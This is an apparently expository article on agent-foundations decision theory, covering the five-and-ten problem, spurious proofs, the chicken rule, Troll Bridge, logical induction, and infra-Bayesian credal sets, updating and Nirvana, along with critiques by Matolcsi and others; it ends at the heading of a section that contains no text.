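# Infra-Bayesian physicalism: deciding by which computations the universe runs, in place of logical counterfactuals

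## The problem: an agent that reasons about its own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can hold beliefs about the world, learn, and choose actions that serve a goal. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in 2021. The theory's agent holds a single belief about both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. From that belief it works out which programs the world runs, including its own. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every possible history of observations, and the agent compares policies by which programs the world would run under each. The theory comes from agent foundations, a small field whose researchers try to describe rational agents precisely enough to prove things about them, mostly with future AI systems in mind.

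Most theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who can work out the best button presses without treating himself as part of the game. Kosoy calls this a Cartesian agent. The best-known formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains it. A real machine is part of the world it acts on and smaller than that world, which may also contain copies of the machine or someone who has read its code. The machine's next action is therefore a fact about the world, and the machine may be able to deduce it before acting.

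### Taking the five-dollar bill

A program must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It should take the ten. But a program with access to its own source code can choose the five without making a logical mistake in its reasoning. This is the five-and-ten problem, which goes back to Benja Fallenstein.

Demski and Garrabrant set this up with two programs. The universe, U, runs the agent and pays out whichever bill the agent picks. The agent, A, searches for a long but limited time for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5, and otherwise it returns 10. One would expect no such proof to exist, so the design looks reasonable.

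This fails because of two facts of logic. First, the "if ... then" in these sentences is the logician's conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Second, by Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P itself. The argument below applies both facts to the sentence P, "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

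1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it (or some other proof with x greater than y) and returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not return 10. The second half of P has a false "if" part, so it is true as well.
4. Hence, if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing beyond the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out and prove this "if".
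5. By Löb's theorem P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The sentence "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only because the agent does not take the ten, and the agent does not take the ten because it has proved the sentence. More thinking time does not help, since an agent that runs out of time before it finds the proof takes the ten dollars.

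The problem does not arise only because the code treats 5 as the action to take on finding a proof and 10 as the default. An agent that looks for any informative proof, shortest first, does take the ten here, because the direct proof is very short. But Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that this can fail if the branch of the universe that pays out the ten includes a long, pointless calculation. The direct proof must then follow the calculation to its end, while the spurious proof can ignore that branch and stays about as short as before. Slepnev also wrote down an agent that accepts a proof from outside and checks it, but a badly behaved proof searcher can give it a valid proof that leads it to the worse action.

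Switching from proofs to probabilities does not remove the difficulty. The usual way to evaluate an action is to condition on it, using P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), where A is the action and B an outcome. If the agent is certain it will not take the ten, then P(A) = 0 for that action and the formula gives 0/0. A standard Bayesian agent that knows its own program has this problem from the start, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what that program outputs.

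A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, the agent is broken, so it expects bad outcomes. If it goes left for that reason, it is reasoning badly, because the damage has nothing to do with what lies on the right.

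Epsilon-exploration, which forces the agent to try each action occasionally at random, at least produces real data, but only about actions that nobody could foresee. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A one-off random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, so exploration could teach the agent that stealing is profitable, even though an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

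### What functional and updateless decision theory ask for

Some decision problems seem to require agents to reason about their own code, although forbidding it would easily avoid these difficulties. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box. It has also put $1,000,000 in a second box, but only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent can take the second box alone or both boxes. Agents that take only the second box get $1,000,000, while those that take both get $1,000, even though the agent's choice cannot change what the boxes contain.

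Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory recommends taking only one box. Under this theory, the agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own program wherever that program runs, including inside the predictor. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent should also choose a whole policy from the standpoint it had before seeing any evidence. In the formulation in *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on the statement that its algorithm always follows that policy.

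Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the updateless part with a card game. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by announcing what he believes. If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws high. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs 25, so an updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden.

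Both theories need the agent to evaluate sentences like "if this program returned 10, the payoff would be such-and-such" for outputs that the program does not in fact give. These sentences are logical counterfactuals. They are harder to evaluate than ordinary counterfactuals, where one can imagine a local change to the world, such as a bridge being closed, and use the laws of nature to work out what would follow. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a matter of arithmetic, and arithmetic could not consistently have come out differently. In classical logic a false statement of arithmetic implies everything, which step 3 above exploits. It is also unclear which other facts should change along with the supposed one. An exact copy of the program should presumably return 10 too, but it is less clear whether a rough imitation should, or a different program that happens to behave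 the same way. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that the agent's control should decrease as the logical correlation weakens, but they have no account of how that would work.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) identified policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two ideas most worth pursuing. Policy selection was already fairly clear, but logical counterfactuals had no accepted definition and still have none. Their companion paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, tried one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search. A graph with a node for the program's output lets one set that node to any value, but drawing the graph requires already knowing which parts of the world depend on the program. The earlier attempts mostly kept looking for a definition. Infra-Bayesian physicalism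 is meant to do without one by working out which programs the world would run under each policy.

### Proof search with a rule against spurious proofs

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) gave the agent a hypothetical device that can tell whether a given sentence has a proof in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent then follows three steps.

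1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff such that S proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, is called "playing chicken with the universe". If S proves only true things, the step never takes effect, because that would make the proved sentence false. The step is useful because it keeps the agent's own action unprovable.

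Slepnev applied the agent to Newcomb's problem, with a universe program that fills the boxes by running the agent's code. From that program, S proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields 1,000. S cannot also prove a different payoff for either action. Proving two different payoffs for the same action would prove that the agent does not take it, and step 1 would then make the agent take it, contradicting the proof. The agent therefore compares the correct payoffs and takes one box.

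Benson-Tilsen asked whether the trick is avoidable. He studied agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, and showed that their choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff they test for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that begins by looking for proofs of "the five yields 5" and "the ten yields 0" takes the five. To guarantee the best result whatever the payoffs are, the agent must first test, for every action, the highest possible payoff or an impossibly high one. That amounts to playing chicken again, because a proof that the agent avoids an action would also prove, vacuously, that the action yields the impossible payoff, and the agent would then take it. The trick is therefore unavoidable for this class of agents, but the class is narrow.

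He was not happy with this rule, because the agent deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the obvious analogue is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. In the framework he considered, that may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

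A more serious objection came later, in the Troll Bridge problem. Demski's *Troll Bridge* credits the problem largely to Sam Eisenstat. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up −10. The agent conditions on its actions, using a probability distribution that assigns zero to anything refutable. It also plays chicken, which means that it crosses if its probability of crossing is exactly zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value and stays put in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only when the chicken rule caused the crossing.

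Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. Crossing cannot have looked better, since the agent's probabilities respect the proof. So the zero-probability rule must have applied, and the troll blows up the bridge. Hence, if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore doesn't cross. Even if the loss were 0.000001 instead of 10, the agent would still pass up a gain of 10, because it is certain that crossing leads to the loss.

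It is debatable whether this reasoning is insane, and a commenter on Demski's post argued that it is sound. The agent cannot know that its own logic is consistent, so some caution about the bridge is fair, but certainty that crossing would end badly is harder to defend. Demski concluded that the chicken rule keeps out one kind of bad Löbian proof but lets in another, and that dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are far more common. He thought a full account of logical counterfactuals might be needed.

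### Conditioning in logical inductors

The agents described so far either see every proof or respect every logical truth, and no real reasoner does that. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including claims about the outputs of long computations and about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. The probabilities are like prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. An agent with such beliefs is uncertain about what its own program will do, so conditioning on an action might make sense.

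It still fails on the five-and-ten problem. The agent faces the choice repeatedly, with a payoff of 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten, and takes whichever action has the higher conditional expectation. If a trader who starts with most of the money in the market bets that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the five and 0 if it takes the ten, the agent takes the five. The first bet was accurate, and the second is void because the agent did not take the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in every later round. This is the market version of the spurious proof, and the general problem is that the agent gets no evidence about actions it does not take.

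Exploration fixes this case, because an agent that takes any action whose probability drops below a small ε ends up taking the ten in all but a fraction ε of rounds. Suppose the payoff is instead (A + 100·P(A = 5)) / 1000, where A is the bill taken and P is the agent's own probability, before acting, that it will take the five. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own beliefs as the predictor. An agent that reliably took the five would get about 0.105 per round, and one that reliably takes the ten gets about 0.01. The exploring agent still settles on the ten, because P is fixed within each round and does not reflect whether the agent is about to explore, so in every experiment the ten pays 0.005 more than the five.

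Updateless choice also fits badly with logical induction. An updateless agent chooses using the beliefs it had before it learned something, which works when a Bayesian prior covers every possibility from the start. But a logical inductor keeps discovering mathematical facts that its earlier beliefs did not properly account for. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* is one later attempt to combine the two.

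The Troll Bridge problem may also recur here. Demski argued that an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 per crossing, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. But *Passing Troll Bridge* reports that the proof looked sketchy and that further discussion suggested the bridge might be passable after all.

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, was the most optimistic of these writers and considered the problem mostly settled, apart from the mathematics. He argued that anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, so the two should be equal. This appears to bring back the Troll Bridge problem. He proposed computing the two separately, so that they agree in every real situation but can differ inside a hypothetical one, which blocks the Löbian argument.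 But he wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out", and none of his proposals covered updateless problems like the card game.

### MIRI and the end of its agent foundations team

Most of this work happened at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Soares, Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen wrote for MIRI, while Dai and Slepnev posted their ideas on the forum LessWrong. According to a January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the institute began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it mainly pursued more engineering-heavy research, which Soares judged at the end of 2020 to have largely failed. It turned to policy and public communication in 2023 because, according to Stewart (2024) in *April 2024 Newsletter*, it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat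 more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development.

Within months, MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but decided against both. The decision was based on how fast AI was moving, so it is little evidence about whether anyone can define a logical counterfactual.

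The team's members did not regard the problem as solved. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant listed logical counterfactuals, environments that contain copies of the agent, and updatelessness about logical facts among the major open problems of decision theory. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he planned to continue working on agent foundations. His main question was when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties, and he still saw confusion about basic concepts as the bottleneck in AI safety.

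Kosoy's work had a looser tie to MIRI. Filan introduced her as a MIRI research associate in the April 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. By mid-2024, ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, was reporting on infra-Bayesian research by its own people and by scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. It said it was separating this work from the rest of the organisation.

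In that interview, Kosoy approached Newcomb's problem differently from the MIRI group. A Bayesian learner has guarantees only if the true environment is among its hypotheses. An environment containing a predictor that simulates the agent cannot be among them, because the agent would have to simulate the predictor. Kosoy and Appel's earlier infra-Bayesian work therefore began with hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed. Kosoy reported that an agent using this approach behaves more or less as functional decision theory would on Newcomb-like problems.

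## Belief as a set of probabilities, choice by the worst case

The obstacle Kosoy pointed to, that the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses, affects much more than Newcomb's problem. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. Learning theorists call the case realizable if the true hypothesis is on the list with a weight above zero, and non-realizable otherwise.

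An agent inside the world is always in the non-realizable case, since a complete model of the world would have to include itself. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this irreflexivity. A second difficulty is that the world may also contain other agents at least as complex as this one.

An agent does not always do badly when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. Gelb's example is an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is the best this agent could do. But if the flips come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the agent never arrives at a good approximation, because at the end of each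 run it gives about 2/3 to the side that will not appear at all in the next, longer run.

Kosoy's standard example is a string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits come from something too complicated to model. Suppose each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, and half of the odd bits are 0, in some intricate pattern. The agent starts with equal weight on two hypotheses. Under A, every bit is 0 with probability 0.9, and under B, every bit is a fair coin flip. A is exactly right about the even bits. But the average log-likelihood of a pair of bits is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 ≈ −1.53 under A, and 2 ln 0.5 ≈ −1.39 under B. After a hundred pairs, the agent typically considers B more than a million times as likely as A. It then treats the even bits as coin flips, because A's poor predictions of the odd bits outweigh its accuracy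 on the even bits.

A third hypothesis, with 0.9 for the even bits and 0.5 for the odd ones, would repair this case. But the odd bits could follow any pattern, and no real agent can hold a list of hypotheses that covers every pattern. Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable learner, does better by using every computable predictor, weighted by simplicity. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that it learns to predict the even bits if they are all 1, whatever the odd bits are. Whether it also does so when the even bits are only probably 1 was still unknown when Matolcsi (2023) reviewed the question in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. A learner that a physical machine could run has only hypotheses that take little compute. In Kosoy's words, quoted by Gelb, Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational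 complexity".

### Credal sets

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For the string of bits, one such hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, whatever the earlier bits were. It puts no condition on the odd bits, so no values they take count against it. The idea comes from imprecise probability theory. Kosoy told Filan that mostly decision theorists and economists had been using that theory.

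A credal set is a set of distributions that contains its own limit points (it is closed) and every mixture of its members (it is convex). For example, if an urn holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions, the credal set for one draw contains every probability of red from 0 to 1. If the agent learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the interval from 0 to 1/4. If it learns instead that the share of red is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, the two intervals together are not convex, because 1/2 is a mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 but lies in neither interval. The agent then has to use the whole range from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect its choices, because the choice rule below gives the same answer for a set and for its closed convex hull.

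Within a credal set the agent does not consider any member more likely than another. This is Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risks that can be measured from those that cannot. Without probabilities for the members, the agent cannot average over them. It uses the worst-case expected loss instead. For a credal set C and a loss L(x) for each outcome x, this is

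E_C[L] = max over P in C of Σₓ P(x) L(x).

The agent picks the action for which this number is smallest.

Suppose that between 20 and 60 of the 100 balls are red. The first action gives a loss of 1 if the ball drawn is red and no loss if it is black. The second gives a loss of 0.45 either way. An agent that averages over the range puts the probability of red at 0.4, so it expects to lose 0.4 with the first action and takes it. An agent that goes by the worst case judges the first action using a probability of 0.6, so it expects to lose 0.6 and takes the second action instead.

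Total uncertainty, written ⊤, is the belief that rules out nothing. Under ⊤, the worst-case expected loss of an action is the largest loss it could lead to. With no information about the urn, the first action has a worst-case expected loss of 1, and the second still has 0.45.

Gelb's main argument for using sets of probabilities is a bet. Each of two yes-no questions has probability 1/2 of the answer being yes. Omega, an agent that is good at predicting both the answers and its opponent, picks one question and offers a bet that wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bet does not influence the true answer, expects to gain 5 cents, so he bets. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one that he will get wrong. On average he loses 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 47.5 cents per round.

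Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the example, keeps the probabilities for the answers but has no single probability for which question Omega will pick. For any way of betting, her credal set includes a distribution under which Omega picks the question she will get wrong. Every way of betting therefore has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, while refusing has an expected payoff of zero, so she refuses. She needs only a hypothesis that leaves Omega's behaviour open, not a model of Omega.

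An infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, each of which is a set of probability distributions. To score an action, it takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by the prior. Most replies to the charge that the agent is too pessimistic depend on this average.

### Updating without breaking the plan

Choice by the worst case has a well-known difficulty with new evidence, because the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, fails. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel and Kosoy published under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa, shows why with a coin example. The example uses rewards, and the losses below are 1 minus those rewards.

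The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, the loss is 0 if the agent names the side that came up and 1 if it does not. In REVERSE HEADS, the loss is 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When it lands heads, saying "tails" costs 0 and saying "heads" costs 1. Before the flip, the two plans worth comparing have these expected losses:

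| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose the agent plans to always say "tails", and the coin lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so updating them separately leaves the agent with COPY, where saying "heads" has a loss of 0 and saying "tails" a loss of 1, and REVERSE HEADS, where the losses are reversed. The worst-case loss is 1 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If saying "heads" in REVERSE HEADS had a loss of 0.9 instead of 1, the agent would depart from the plan, although "always tails" would still be the better plan before the coin toss.

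The agent lost track of what would have happened had the coin landed tails. Saying "tails" in that case costs 0 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, which contributes 0 and 0.25 to the expected loss from the start. The infra-Bayesian update keeps these amounts. It also keeps the probability of the observation as a weight, where Bayes' rule would divide it out:

- Saying "heads" now scores 0.5 × 0 + 0 = 0 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.75.
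- Saying "tails" now scores 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5.

These are the numbers in the table, so the agent says "tails" as planned. In general, each element of the updated belief is a pair (m, b), where m is a distribution restricted to what the agent observed, without rescaling it to sum to 1, and b is the expected loss from the histories that did not happen. This makes the agent dynamically consistent, which means that it prefers one continuation to another after an observation only if it would have preferred the corresponding plan at the start. Unlike a Bayesian, the agent cannot update without a loss function and a plan for the cases that did not occur.

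Much of this comes from economics. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which a person chooses as if maximizing the worst expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. Their later paper, *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, described a family of update rules in which one compares options after an event as though some fixed option had determined the outcome wherever the event did not occur. The infra-Bayesian rule uses the agent's own plan as that fixed option. Kosoy has said that infra-Bayesianism adds the combination with reinforcement learning, where an agent acts many times and one can ask whether it learns, and the application to problems like Newcomb's.

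One commenter on the 2020 post did not see why the agent should listen to its past self. In the version of the game where "heads" brings a loss of 0.9, someone who has seen the coin land heads risks losing 0.9 by saying "heads" and 1 by saying "tails", so "heads" seems better. Kosoy replied that the same objection applies to Bayes' rule, since a prior is subjective too and nothing forces a person to stay faithful to it. She also argued that guarantees about learning are stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. This is a good reason for someone designing a learner, but it does not show that the commenter's preference is irrational.

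### Contributions and Nirvana

After an update, the weights in m add up to less than 1. In Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), objects of this kind are the basic material of belief. A contribution on a set X of outcomes is an assignment θ of non-negative weights with a total of at most 1. An ordinary probability distribution is a contribution whose total is exactly 1. An ultracontribution Θ is a set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward closed, which means that if θ is in the set, so is every contribution that gives no outcome more weight than θ does. The worst-case expected loss has the same form as before:

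E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) L(x), for losses L(x) ≥ 0.

The three conditions add no information. Losses are never negative, so a smaller contribution never has a higher expected loss than a larger one, and including it does not change the maximum. Including mixtures or limit points does not change it either. If two sets give the same worst-case expected loss for every L, adding every contribution that leaves those losses unchanged turns them into the same set. Each state of belief therefore has exactly one ultracontribution. Total uncertainty ⊤ is the set of all contributions. At the other extreme, the set that contains only the zero contribution gives every loss function an expected loss of 0.

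An ultracontribution does not include the number b, so it can represent the result of an update only if the loss on the histories that did not happen is zero. Otherwise, the agent needs the pairs.

Missing weight affects the expected loss as if it were the probability of an outcome with no loss, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana. A contribution with a total of 0.7 gets the same score as a distribution that has the same weights and puts the remaining 0.3 on Nirvana. If a belief rules out an option completely, all the weight is missing, and the option scores 0, the best possible score.

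This lets the theory describe a predictor without simulating one. In Newcomb's problem, the belief covers the case where the predictor expected the agent to take one box and the case where it expected the agent to take both. In either case, an action that contradicts the prediction is impossible and so leads to Nirvana. The loss is the share of the largest conceivable payoff, $1,001,000, that the agent fails to get.

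- If the agent takes one box, the first case gives $1,000,000, a loss of about 0.001, and the second gives Nirvana, a loss of 0. The worst case is 0.001.
- If the agent takes both boxes, the first case gives Nirvana, a loss of 0, and the second gives $1,000, a loss of about 0.999. The worst case is 0.999.

The agent takes one box. The worst case is never one in which the prediction is wrong, because that case is too good, so the agent reasons as though the predictor were always right. In the 2020 introduction, Nirvana was an extra rule that gave either an infinite reward or the highest ordinary reward forever. The infinite-reward version covers more decision problems but works only for policies that do not randomise. The agent can still use a random number generator, but the theory treats it as part of the environment, which may bias or read it. Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from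 a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from stating the mathematics in its most elegant form.

Nirvana also has a similar effect to the chicken rule in Slepnev's proof-searching agent. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof gave taking the ten a payoff of 0. With Nirvana, a belief that rules out taking the ten gives that option a loss of 0, the best possible, so the agent wants to take it. The convention is risky when the belief is mistaken. If an agent is wrongly certain that it cannot press a button, it assigns a loss of 0 to pressing the button, whatever the button does.

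### Objections to choosing by the worst case

The usual objection is that choosing by the worst case is far too pessimistic. One reader of the 2020 post pointed out that in the worst case he has a stroke in the next few seconds, yet he does not choose his policies with that in mind. Another imagined an agent that does not understand some particle, processes experimental data on an insecure computer, concludes that the computer now hosts a hostile superintelligence, and blows up the laboratory. Kosoy replied to both that the agent does not begin in total uncertainty. It has a prior over many hypotheses, some of which put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. If such a hypothesis holds up, the agent learns it and plans accordingly. The agent then assumes the worst only about what no hypothesis lets it learn.

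Appel gave a similar answer about the odd bits. Suppose another agent chooses them and seems to choose 1 slightly more often than 0. An agent whose only hypothesis left the odd bits unconstrained would never bet on them. If it also had a hypothesis in which they are partly predictable, it would do something like bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. So the agent's caution depends mostly on its prior, which the theory does not specify.

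Kosoy's reason for using the worst case, rather than, say, the best, is that it gives a guarantee. If the agent can learn its class of hypotheses, and the true environment belongs to one of the sets in that class, then in the long run the agent does at least as well as the best worst-case score for that set. Best-case reasoning gives no such guarantee. This is a strong argument for the rule as a tool for proving things, but a weaker one for an agent that cares more about doing well on average than about having a guarantee.

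*Knightian uncertainty*, an older post that rejects the rule outright, shows that the option with the best worst-case expected value need not be safe. In its example, an agent must choose drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it has. Drawer A gives a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning $99,300 in the first box or $99,500 in the second, so its expected value is $3 or $5. Drawer B always pays $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. The minimum expected value is $3 for A and $2 for B, so the rule selects A, and the agent will almost certainly lose $1,000. Compared with B, A's expected value is only $1 higher in the first box and is $5 lower in the second.

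Appel stressed in the discussion of the 2020 post that the rule concerns worst-case expected value, not the worst outcome, since an agent that guarded against the worst outcome would spend all its effort on disasters. That is a reason not to make the rule more cautious, but the choice in the drawer example is still odd. It is less odd if the numbers are utilities, because then an expected value of 3 really is better than a certain 2. But the agent still ignores the second box entirely, whereas an agent that gave each box a probability of 1/2 would choose B, with an average of 6 against 4.

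#### Hypotheses under which nothing matters

A hypothesis that allows everything, written ⊤, has no effect on the agent's decisions, even though it allows a meteor that kills the agent whatever it does. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to an ordinary hypothesis and 0.05 to ⊤, and losses can reach 1 under every action. The score of each action is then 0.95 times its worst-case loss under the ordinary hypothesis, plus 0.05. The 0.05 is the same for every action, so the agent acts as if it were certain of the ordinary hypothesis.

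The harder cases are hypotheses under which the agent is nearly doomed but can still do a little. One commenter proposed that if a malicious power could use any energy available nearby, the agent should burn the energy first. Appel worked out that the agent acts normally as long as the probability that things are normal, times the loss from burning the energy in that case, exceeds the probability of the malicious power, times the gain from burning it. An ordinary Bayesian weighs an unlikely threat in the same way, and both can go wrong if the prior gives strange threats too much weight. Appel also warned against treating "Murphy", the nickname for whatever picks the worst case, as a real opponent, since it only stands for the maximum in the formula.

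#### Matolcsi's review

David Matolcsi studied the theory for some months as a MATS scholar and published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023. The technical argument is in the companion post that also discusses the even bits. He asked whether an infra-Bayesian agent does better than a classical one in environments that its hypotheses do not describe. A policy can do well in every environment on a classical agent's list and still have what he calls a failure mode, a pattern of observations after which it starts acting foolishly. If every hypothesis makes the pattern extremely unlikely, the failure barely lowers the policy's expected performance, so the usual guarantees don't rule it out, even though the pattern might be common in the real world.

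Matolcsi found that sets do help here. Take the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (a number not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere, and suppose that each 1 causes the agent some loss. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence, but a simple one describes much of it by saying that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the rest could be anything. For a sensible agent, the worst case under this hypothesis is a 1 at all the remaining positions, which make up two thirds of the sequence. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so the true sequence has nearly as many 1s. If the agent had a failure mode for the true sequence, that sequence would be the worst case, because the loss from the agent's foolish actions would outweigh the few missing 1s. A policy that does well under the hypothesis therefore cannot have this failure mode, even though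 the hypothesis describes the sequence only partially.

The weakness appears when things go better than any hypothesis explains. Suppose Matolcsi's agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The worst case under its hypotheses does not include this luck, so its plan does not cover the situation, and it has no reason not to touch the stove. Matolcsi considered adding hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world is on average, but he could not make this work because the average needs a time frame. If the time frame is fixed, an environment with longer and longer good and bad stretches will refute the hypothesis, and if it is tied to the agent's lifespan, the agent can no longer learn whether the hypothesis is true.

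Kosoy first objected that the agent touches the stove in order to explore, which any learner has to do. Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished exploring the stove. Kosoy then worked through a small example that supports part of Matolcsi's complaint. It has two observations, p with a loss of 0 and q with a loss of 1, and two actions, a with a loss of 0 and b with a loss of 0.1. Under ⊤ the worst case is q every time. Always taking a is optimal, but so is taking b after seeing p and a otherwise, because both policies have the same worst-case loss. In the worst case p never comes, and if it does come, the loss is already 1 lower than it would be after q, and b adds only 0.1.

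As a remedy, she proposed requiring policies to remain optimal when a little random noise is added, so that p sometimes occurs and the waste counts. Under ⊤, only "always take a" meets this requirement. She then withdrew the general version because two hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can both be true, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove from time to time. If the prior is rich enough, there is always some way that touching it could help, and an agent with a perfect model of its environment would never be pleasantly surprised.

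Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. He doubted that an agent smaller than its environment could hold hypotheses detailed enough to give strong guarantees. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be rich and still take little enough computation to use. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing time would almost work, and fails only because certain computational problems are hard. She also pointed to deep learning, where simple algorithms work across many domains. That makes such a prior plausible, but nobody has constructed one. In a separate post, Matolcsi also argued that infra-Bayesian pessimism leads naturally to the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never increases the agent's loss.

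The theory has changed since 2020, and Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend the original sequence as an introduction because its notation is obsolete. They refer newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which begins with credal sets and introduces contributions only in its fifth part, where Newcomb's problem and similar problems require them.

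## One belief about physics and about what programs output

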